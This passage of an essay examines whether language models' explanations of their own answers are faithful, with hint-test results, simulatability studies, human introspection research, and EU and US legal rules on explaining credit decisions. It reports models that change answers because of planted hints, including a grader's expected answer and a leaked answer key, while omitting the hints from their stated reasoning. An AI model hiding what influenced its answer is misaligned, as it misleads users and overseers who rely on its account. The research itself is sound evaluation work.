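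Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with published weights, some of them from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested, which happened 10,276 times. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the chain of thought in each of these cases acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall, 69.7 per cent did, ranging from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. Model size made little difference.

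Young also used a method that searched each chain for telltale phrases such as "the professor believes", then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
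| Data tags attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods give the most different results for the hint that states a professor's view. If a chain of thought mentions the professor but presents the same answer as independently reached, the phrase search counts it as disclosure, whereas Sonnet had to classify whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Depending on the method, the same texts can therefore be used to claim that models disclose the professor's view almost always or about half the time.

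The rise from 25 or 39 per cent to 69.7 per cent is not evidence of progress either. DeepSeek-R1 also scored higher in Young's version, at 74.8 per cent, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

Users who see only a model's final answer learn much less about what influenced it than users who can also read its reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8 per cent it mentioned the hint in neither.

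### Incomplete or unfaithful

A chain of thought that leaves out the hint may still be accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network spreads its computation over a vast number of steps, so any account in a few sentences must omit most of them.

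In one study, researchers gave hints to three small models. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought didn't mention it. When the researchers replaced the whole of such a chain with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one. In another test of these chains, they trained the model to forget a single step of its reasoning. For one of the Llama models, at least half the chains they could test contained a step whose loss changed the answer. Many of these chains were therefore connected to the answer, but that doesn't show that they described its causes correctly.

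Zaman and Srivastava also asked how often a mention of the hint would turn up if the model wrote several chains. Suppose it writes n chains that end in the hinted answer, and c of them mention the hint. The chance that at least one of k chains, picked at random, mentions it is:

faithful@k = 1 − (ways to pick k chains from the n − c that don't mention the hint) / (ways to pick k chains from all n)

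If two of ten chains mention the hint, a random sample of five has a probability of about 0.78 (1 − 56/252) of including at least one mention. For the hint about a professor, this probability reached almost 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B with sixteen chains. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two models, and extra chains hardly raised it for hints in data tags or visual markers.

They take the rise to mean that the chains were incomplete. But if a model mentions a hint in only 13 per cent of its chains, there is about an 89 per cent chance that at least one of sixteen chains will mention it, and a user normally sees one chain. Drawing more chains also doesn't give any single chain more space. Young reports that in the Anthropic study, the chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, which suggests that lack of space wasn't the main cause of the omissions there.

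They found that a chain of thought can pass on part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. For example, a suggestion that the answer is B might lead the model to write a more favourable account of B, which then makes B more probable. Every sentence of that account would have influenced the answer, but the reader would not learn about the suggestion.

Whether such an omission matters depends on the question. By Lipton's rule, an explanation of why the model chose B rather than C must include a difference between the two histories. If the model would have chosen C without the professor's opinion, that opinion is the difference, and an explanation that leaves it out does not answer the question, however accurate the rest is. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude from this kind of evidence that chains of thought can still be used for communication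 and monitoring, but should not be accepted as explanations without a separate check.

### Predicting the next answer

The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from a test that needs no planted hints. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a 60-year-old patient and cites the patient's age. If the explanation is faithful, it should help an observer guess what the model will predict for a similar patient who is 35. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this with what they call normalized simulatability gain:

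gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If observers guess 70 per cent of the model's answers correctly without the explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent, which is the share of their errors that the explanations removed. A negative gain means the explanations made the guesses worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They took 1,000 pairs of related questions from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Explanations from all 18 models helped the observers, which were five other language models. The gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in plain accuracy. The conclusion was the same for the reasoning text that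 models wrote before answering.

Depending on the model, about 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men.

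The average gain was only 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8 per cent on diabetes. Some of the remaining errors occurred because the models answered inconsistently, and no explanation can help an observer predict a random draw. But an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have reached a gain of 77.8 per cent, while observers given that model's explanations reached 35.6 per cent. All the observers were language models, so the results show that the explanations contain useful information, but not that a patient or a loan applicant could use it.

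### Why the two tests disagree

Suppose a doctor's question to a model includes the remark that a colleague suspects heart disease. The model predicts heart disease and explains that the patient is 60 and has chest pain. Without the remark, it would have predicted no disease, so the explanation fails the hint test because it omits the remark. The explanation could still do well on the prediction test, where the related questions change only the patient's age or symptoms. If the model uses age and chest pain as it described, an observer who has read the explanation will predict its answers to those questions better.

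A hint test checks whether an explanation includes one particular cause, while a prediction test checks whether the explanation improves guesses about a particular set of related questions. A model can therefore do badly on the first and well on the second. Hint tests also become less informative as models improve, because planted hints change stronger models' answers less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Mayne and colleagues designed their test partly for this reason.

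But a false explanation can also score well on the prediction test. The related questions came from real records, in which features tend to occur together. In the earlier loan example, an observer told "because you rent" could predict every decision in the bank's records, even though the model used only income.

### Judging explanations by their use

In their July 2026 position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that researchers should also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful, and think the usual tests can't settle whether they are faithful, because a model may give different answers to the same prompt or change its answer when someone removes a comma. It may also keep rating a review as positive after testers delete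 every positive word, and asking for an explanation can itself change the answer.

They suggest that people treat a self-explanation as an argument to assess. A medical model, for instance, could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The woman with the mortgage could also assess the explanation she gets. If the reason given for choosing a fixed rate is that her budget leaves no room for higher payments, she can check whether that is true. It may be a good reason even if it did not influence the model.

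Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves raise the objection that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and they say that usefulness should complement faithfulness, not replace it. Their proposal is therefore more limited than the title suggests, but how limited it is depends on what the person is relying on the explanation for. A refused applicant who pays off a credit card because the explanation cited her debts has wasted her money if they weren't the real cause.

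The woman with the mortgage needs less, since she can check the argument about her budget herself. She would still want to know if the company had told the model to recommend fixed rates, because every point in its argument could be correct even if it left out the points against them.

### Training models to describe themselves

A model explaining its own output has some access to its earlier computation, because it reuses numbers it calculated for previous tokens. Ordinary training doesn't reward it for reporting that computation correctly, so researchers have tried adding training that does.

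In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to answer questions about themselves. The researchers could establish the answers by experiment, such as what an internal feature responds to or which words in a prompt influenced the output. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could describe some new cases correctly. A model was generally better at explaining its own computations than other models were at explaining them, including more capable ones.

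Much of the work in this area relies on planted hints, and the results may not extend far beyond them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. They therefore built a system in which an AI agent finds unexpected behaviour in a model's replies in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. Each investigation costs about one or two dollars.

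Gemma-3-27B was prompted to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 replies, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the two parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the names "max" and "min" had apparently caused it. This explanation is short, plain and well supported, and the evidence for it came from editing the prompt rather than from asking Gemma.

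Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models on thousands of such results. Each model saw one of its own earlier replies and had to say whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed it. Both models improved considerably, including on planted hints, which they had not been trained on. Their scores came close to those of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the conversation. Three tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, did not help with the same kind of prediction.

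Training the models to write explanations in their own words worked less well. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a hint had caused its answer rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model's did not improve. On other behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak observers and misled strong ones, because their predictions were confident and specific but often wrong. A user who asks "why?" wants the model to find the cause, which is harder than answering yes or no to a proposed one.

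A model that predicts itself well may not be using any inside knowledge. To test this, researchers train a second model on the same facts about the first and compare how well the two predict the first model's behavior. Karvonen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. Earlier results conflict. Binder and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could learn to predict their own answers to simple questions better than other models could, but they found no such advantage with planted hints, while Li and colleagues did find one.

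Mayne and colleagues also replaced each self-explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The self-explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, a difference the researchers attribute to privileged self-knowledge. But the other models' explanations still provided roughly 90 per cent of the benefit, even though those models had not been trained on the first model's behaviour. A model might explain itself slightly better because it tends to give similar weight to the same facts each time, without observing its own workings.

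### People who explain their choices

Psychologists compared people's explanations with outsiders' guesses long before anyone did so with language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers picked the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have affected them.

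Nisbett and Wilson reviewed many such experiments and concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices, so they infer a likely cause from common beliefs about why people do things. In several experiments, observers who had only heard the situation described gave much the same reasons as the participants. Claude's account of carrying the one fits this pattern, since anyone who knew how schools teach addition but had not looked inside the network would say the same.

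Later critics thought the conclusion too sweeping. Smith and Miller pointed out in 1978 that in many of the experiments each participant experienced only one condition, and so could not notice the difference between conditions that the researchers saw. Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that people can report accurately on what they are attending to while they work on a problem, and that reports go wrong mainly when people reconstruct their reasons afterwards. These two kinds of report resemble a model's chain of thought and its self-explanation, although a person who thinks aloud is reporting thoughts, while a model's written steps are also inputs to its next ones.

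In 2014, Newell and Shanks suggested that the shoppers in the stockings study had examined the pairs from left to right and favoured the latest one if it seemed no worse than the one before. On this account, the immediate cause of their choices was the order of inspection, so they were partly right to deny that position had influenced them. Hint tests can go wrong in the same way if the model responded to something other than the cause the researchers described.

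People can give fluent, sincere and reasonable explanations that are false, so these qualities are poor evidence that a model's explanation is true. Networks and people may still go wrong for different reasons. Models learn to explain from text that people wrote, and may reproduce the form of human explanations whatever is happening inside them. The unreliability of human explanations also doesn't excuse a company from checking a model's, because a model is much easier to test than a shopper. An engineer can restore the exact context, change one word and run the model again, but Nisbett and Wilson could not send a shopper back to the table with no memory of the first visit.

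## What the law requires an explanation to contain

A court will order a bank to give a refused applicant only the explanation the law entitles her to. How much the law requires matters because a bank may be able to meet a modest requirement but not an ambitious one. In both Europe and the United States, the law mainly requires information about the facts in her file, and hardly any about the network's internal workings.

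### A file full of arithmetic

In *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, the computer scientist Edward Lee predicts that if a badly written law simply required "algorithmic transparency", banks would offer customers a file of several gigabytes listing every arithmetic operation behind each loan decision. For the invented loan network, the file might begin with 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and continue to the final score.

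Such a file would be complete and perfectly faithful. It would explain the mechanism down to single multiplications, but the applicant would learn nothing from it about whether the refusal was justified or what she could do next. Lee, who has written programs of this kind, says he has no clue how they reach a particular decision, though policy makers tend to assume that the programmers, at least, could explain it to her.

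### A phone contract for €10 a month

A bank in the European Union could not satisfy the law with Lee's file. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

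Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, partly because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the question. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also sent her a score that, according to the Vienna court that referred the case, showed very good credit standing. This explanation was short and easy to read, but it could hardly have described the process that led to the refusal.

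The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose at least the data it had processed, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

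The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The company must meet this standard even when the calculation is complex. For credit profiles like CK's, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

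The Court therefore requires a statement that is short, in plain language and true of the process, three conditions that some researchers think can't be met together. It can require all three because it asks mainly about the inputs, which are the person's own data. Under the judgment, the company has to describe the formula only in outline, as part of the procedure, and doesn't have to explain how the formula got its weights.

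An explanation may also need to cover more than personal data. Suppose a lender used a chat model with a hidden instruction to refuse self-employed people. The instruction isn't data about the applicant, but it is surely one of the principles "actually applied", so an explanation that mentioned only her income would be inadequate. The duty to explain can also extend beyond the company that refuses the customer. The phone operator refused CK, but the agency calculated the score. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court had held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily, so such an agency can't escape the duty because another company sent the refusal.

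CK still needed a way to check whether what the agency told her was true. The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless without one, since any company could supply false information. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list, but it said the agency had to explain any difference between its actual profile of CK and the result it had sent her.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that further disclosure would reveal a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access in such cases. The Court ruled that the GDPR does not permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give them to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This allows two explanations of one decision. A judge can examine the formula with an expert's help, and the customer gets a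 few sentences that the judge has been able to check against it.

The rules could still change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendments were still under negotiation when separate changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026.

### Decisions that a person signs

If a loan officer considers the network's score and makes up her own mind, the decision isn't based solely on automated processing, and the GDPR right may not apply. The AI Act covers some of these cases. Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation from an organisation that used the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision about them. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit assessment but not critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or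 affect the person in a similarly significant way, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one.

The applicant is entitled to a clear and meaningful account of the AI system's part in the decision, and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The explanation therefore covers the whole organisation's decision, in which the network's score is one input among several. A bank might write, "Our system gave you a low score. The loan officer could have overruled it, but decided not to because your job ends in March." That would explain the system's role without giving any reason for the score. The wording doesn't make clear whether the "main elements" include such reasons. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by a federation of European consumer groups,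 argues that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An applicant can do little to challenge her score if she knows only that it was low.

It is unclear when this right begins. The Act as a whole applies from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, and the new date for those on the Act's list of uses is 2 December 2027. The National Law Review names credit assessment among the uses affected. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments don't mention it, so on a literal reading it has applied since August.

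The right to an explanation under Article 86 may not help anyone yet, because it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, and a court might well agree. The amended Act also covers systems already in use before the high-risk rules start only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that keeps its present network might therefore never owe an explanation under Article 86.

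### Principal reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled applicants who are refused credit to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to give the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

According to the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that uses a scoring system must name factors that the system actually scored, even when their connection with repayment is obscure, as with the age of a car. It may not substitute a more plausible reason. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. It also doesn't have to explain its weights or the records behind them. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to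 help.

Choosing the principal reasons requires a comparison, and the commentary accepts more than one. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose that a higher number of points is better and that the figures are these:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
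|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 35 | 28 |
| Debts | 25 | 35 | 38 |

Compared with people who narrowly passed, the applicant scores 15 points lower on her payment record and 10 lower on her debts. Compared with all applicants, she scores 8 points lower on her payment record and 13 lower on her debts. The main reason for her rejection is therefore her payment record by the first method and her debts by the second, and the lender may use either. Both methods suit old-fashioned scorecards, which award separate points for each factor. Because a neural network doesn't score factors separately, a lender that uses one needs something like attribution scores, which also change with the baseline chosen for comparison.

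In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the view that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying that its algorithm is too complex to understand. In a second circular, in 2023, the Bureau warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on the regulation's sample form if it isn't the real reason. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it would remain if both circulars were withdrawn.

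### Two letters about one refusal

The Court of Justice's suggestion about varying a person's data resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended in 2017. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. A company can find such a change by running the network many times, without disclosing its weights.

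Their method searches for an altered application x′ that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the network's score for the altered application, the target is the score needed for approval, and λ is a number that the search raises until the score is close enough to the target. The last term is the distance between the altered application and the real one. For this, they divide the change in each entry by how much that entry typically varies between people, and add up the results:

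d(x, x′) = sum of |change in entry| / typical variation of that entry

The applicant from the start has three late payments, debts equal to 50 per cent of her income, and a score of 0.41, when she needs 0.60. Suppose the bank finds that with no late payments she would have scored 0.66, and that with debts of 30 per cent she would have scored 0.61. It could write either of these letters:

- "We would have approved you if you had had no late payments in the past two years."
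- "We would have approved you if your debts had been 30 per cent of your income instead of 50."

Both are exactly true, and each explains well why the bank refused her rather than approved her. If late payments typically vary by one and the debt share by 10 percentage points, the first change has a distance of 3 / 1 = 3 and the second 20 / 10 = 2, so the bank would send the letter about her debts. But if the bank measured variation among first-time buyers, whose debt shares might typically vary by only 5 points, the second distance would be 20 / 5 = 4, and it would send the letter about late payments. Wachter and colleagues recognised that there is often more than one useful counterfactual and suggested giving people several.

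The two letters differ in what she can do with them. She can pay off debts, but she can only wait for a late payment to become more than two years old. Neither letter guarantees her a loan. If she uses her savings to clear her debts, another entry on the form will change. The bank may also have a new network by the time she applies again.

Counterfactuals also leave out how the network computes the score from the form, and everything about the loans it learned from. More worryingly, the bank can choose which true counterfactual to send. If a different postcode would also have raised her score above 0.60, a letter that mentions only her debts would be accurate but would hide possible discrimination. That is a good reason to let regulators run their own tests instead of relying on the letters.

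### What courts already ask of people

The law has a long history of demanding reasons from human beings, and Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, looked there for a standard. The group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists found that American law varies a great deal in when it demands an explanation. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but nobody can make a jury say why it believed a witness. What an explanation has to contain varies much less. It should answer at least one of these questions:

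- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

None of these requires a record of the calculation. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that people can explain their decisions without knowing how signals moved through their neurons, and they conclude that AI systems can usually provide the explanations the law requires of people. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, for example, a tester can change only the applicant's race and run the system again. If the result changes, that is a sufficient explanation in law, and the company doesn't have to reveal its algorithm.

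They also propose treating the program that writes explanations, the explainer, as separate from the one that makes decisions. A regulator could then test how often the two agree about similar applicants, and require explanations to hold for a certain share of decisions rather than all of them.

The claim that this is feasible seems right for the second question, because running the network again with one entry changed gives a definite answer. It seems too optimistic for the first, because "the main factors" depend on the method and the baseline, as the American rules on credit show. The third question requires other people's data, which is one reason the expert in Vienna wanted a year of scores and the Court of Justice sends such material to a judge.

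The race test can fail too, because a network can infer race from other information, such as shopping patterns. Changing the entry for race then makes no difference, and if the form has no such entry, there is nothing to change. Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that companies must be allowed to collect sensitive data to look for these proxies. They also concede that the questions are harder to answer when the inputs are pixels. To show that a camera system doesn't discriminate by gender, a tester would need a second face that matched the first in every way except gender. The explainer can only use concepts people have taught it from examples, so it works best when the law lists the relevant concepts in advance.

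### One standard for people and machines

All this is still more than many human decision-makers have to provide. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that people who call for transparent algorithms often apply a double standard. Nobody, including the person deciding, can inspect the processes that produce a human decision. Yet we let officials and judges explain their decisions by what they believed and wanted, without asking about their brains. Zerilli and colleagues contend that if such explanations are good enough for people, it is unreasonable to demand the inner workings of a machine.

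People's stated reasons are often unreliable, as Nisbett and Wilson showed with their shoppers. Lee cites a study of Israeli parole hearings in which judges refused parole more often the longer it had been since their last food break. The judges could have given a respectable legal reason for each refusal. Critics replied that the order of the cases wasn't random, so hunger may not have been the cause, but the judges' reasons couldn't have settled whether it was.

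European law treats automated and human decisions differently. The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions that a machine makes alone, so if a loan officer refuses an applicant without using any software, that right doesn't require the bank to explain why. American credit law requires a lender to give specific reasons for a refusal whether a person or a machine made the decision.

The usual argument for holding machines to a stricter standard is that people can be questioned and held responsible. An applicant can ask a loan officer what she meant, point out a mistake and complain to her manager. The officer can lose her job for lying. By giving reasons, she also commits herself to treating the next applicant the same way or explaining why not. A network cannot be penalised like this, and an explanation that a program attaches to its output commits nobody unless the law makes the bank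 answer for it.

This argument strongly supports having a responsible person, which the GDPR's right to human intervention provides. It gives less support to demanding more detail about the calculation, since Lee's file of arithmetic can't be cross-examined either. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended holding AI systems to a similar standard as people for now, but noted that the two have different strengths. A network can repeat a decision exactly and feels no social pressure. But a doctor can usually reconstruct her reasons if a patient sues, whereas a company must decide in advance to store what its system received and did. If a bank has overwritten the network it used last year, it can't check any explanation of that network's refusals.

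## What is lost when plain English is required

A legislature could go further than today's laws and ban any network whose outputs its owner can't explain in ordinary words. Critics expect such a rule to make predictions less accurate. They also warn that short explanations leave out too much, mislead readers, and encourage reasons made up to satisfy an audience.

### Less accurate predictions

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern neural networks, told *Wired* in 2018 that requiring AI systems to explain their decisions would be a disaster. He said people can't explain most of their own judgements, so anyone who insists on an explanation gets an invented story. He wanted regulators to look at results instead. In 2020 he asked on Twitter whether an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works should be illegal if it cured 90 per cent of cancer patients and a human surgeon cured 80 per cent.

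The ethicist Alex John London made a fuller case in 2019 for putting careful testing ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies moods. Convincing theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they thought this made it less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If 100 of the people a clinic screens have cancer, and one program detects 95 of them while a more readable one detects 90, choosing the readable program means missing five more cases.

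Some buyers accept a loss of accuracy in exchange for rules they can read. The science magazine Nautilus reports that Dmitry Malioutov, a researcher at IBM, built a neural network for a large insurance company and also offered it a less accurate set of readable rules. The company chose the rules because its staff could relate to them more, even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. In *Data over dialogue*, Hatherley (2025) applies London's phrase "lethal prejudice" to the opposite preference, suggesting that favoring the more accurate but opaque system may itself be one. Patients depend on how well the doctor and the program do together, and a doctor who can't follow a program may ignore it when it is right.

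The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who also argues that no separate explanation can match a network perfectly, denies that readable models are usually less accurate. On structured data, meaning tables whose columns already stand for something, such as age or income, she finds little difference between complex and simple methods once someone has prepared the data well. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years:

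- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- If the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- If the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, the commercial program that ProPublica had criticised. Rudin and Joanna Radin reported a similar result for credit in 2019. On loan data that FICO had released for a competition, neural networks and simple models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

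Rudin's explanation is that a table of data usually allows many different models that are about equally accurate, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. This isn't guaranteed, but a bank can easily test it by training both kinds of model on its own records. The argument doesn't extend to everything networks do. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) reports that Jennifer Wortman Vaughan of Microsoft Research largely agrees with people who want readable models wherever the stakes are high, but it adds that anyone who wants to learn from images or text still needs deep networks. A ban on opaque models would therefore end chat assistants, though it might barely reduce the accuracy of a lender's predictions.

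### The asthma rule

In the 1990s, a team in Pittsburgh trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk, so that hospitals could treat them at home. Neural networks were right more often than any other method. Another method produced rules that people could read, and according to Nautilus, one of these was to send patients with asthma home. In the records, these patients almost never developed severe complications, because the hospitals' policy was to put them in intensive care.

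Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described the case in 2015, concluded that the networks had certainly learned the same pattern, although nobody could see it in their weights. They also showed that hospitals could have a model that was both readable and accurate. Their model adds up a separate curve for each risk factor, and a few more for pairs of factors, so a doctor can look at the part for asthma and correct it. It scored 0.858 on the pneumonia data, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Random forests, a more complicated method, scored slightly lower, at 0.846.

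London draws a different lesson from the case. The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual treatment, and the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who needed treatment. He thinks developers should test a model for one specific use and restrict it to that use. He seems right about the mistake, but somebody still had to notice it. Testing the networks on more records from the same hospitals would not have helped, because asthma patients did well in those records too. The team found the problem because they could read a rule and knew enough medicine to be alarmed by it.

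### Readable concepts inside a network

For images and text, researchers have tried to build networks that are readable in part. A concept bottleneck model sends every prediction through a layer of named concepts:

input x → concepts c → output y

For a photograph of a bird, c might contain 0.9 for "red wings" and 0.1 for "curved beak". A weighted sum of these numbers then gives a score for each species. Developers train the first step, which produces c, on photographs that people have labelled with the concepts. If the bird's wings are actually brown, a user can change the 0.9 to 0 and see whether the predicted species changes.

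Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5 per cent of bird species, compared with between 20 and 24 per cent for the versions with a bottleneck. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network, so the loss of accuracy depends on how well the chosen concepts cover the task. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes later designs that recover the lost performance, such as hybrid models, which add a second channel for unnamed information. Hybrid models are more accurate because some information bypasses the named concepts, so a list of those concepts no longer fully explains the output.

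The company Guide Labs has applied the idea to a language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and more than 33,000 named concepts. To train it, they built a program that labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. Just before the model produces a token, the token's score is a sum of three parts:

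score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose the score for "fixed" is 3.2, of which 1.5 comes from named concepts such as mortgage advice, 1.3 from unnamed ones and 0.4 from the remainder. Named and unnamed concepts together then account for 2.8 / 3.2, or 87.5 per cent, of the score. Madsen and colleagues report an average of 87.6 per cent for the model before they trained it to follow instructions. But in the example, named concepts account for less than half of the score, and the percentage would be the same if all 2.8 came from unnamed concepts. The developers kept the remainder because removing it lowered the model's performance too much.

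The sum is exact, which is rare for an explanation of a language model, but it covers only the last step. The usual kind of large, opaque network still determines how active each concept is. The statement "It said 'fixed' because the concept of mortgage advice was active" can therefore be true without explaining why that concept was active.

The developers compared Steerling with other open models of similar size. The figures are average percentages over seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

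| Model | Base version | Instruction version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call both versions competitive. The base version is about 11 per cent below the average of the other models, but the instruction version, which a chat service would use, is about 26 per cent below. The table can't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the other models took 2 to 16 times as much computation to train. All the models are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026.

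Smaller experiments in the same paper better isolate how much the concept layer hurts performance. The developers trained pairs of models with and without the layer on the same data, over a thousandfold range of computation. The effect was small and did not grow with scale. Some results are hard to take literally, since the fitted curves imply that very large models would do better with the concept layer than without it. The developers point out that the layer made up about 89 per cent of the weights in the smallest models, which hurt their performance and made the improvement with size look steeper. The results are encouraging, but they come from the company that makes the model.

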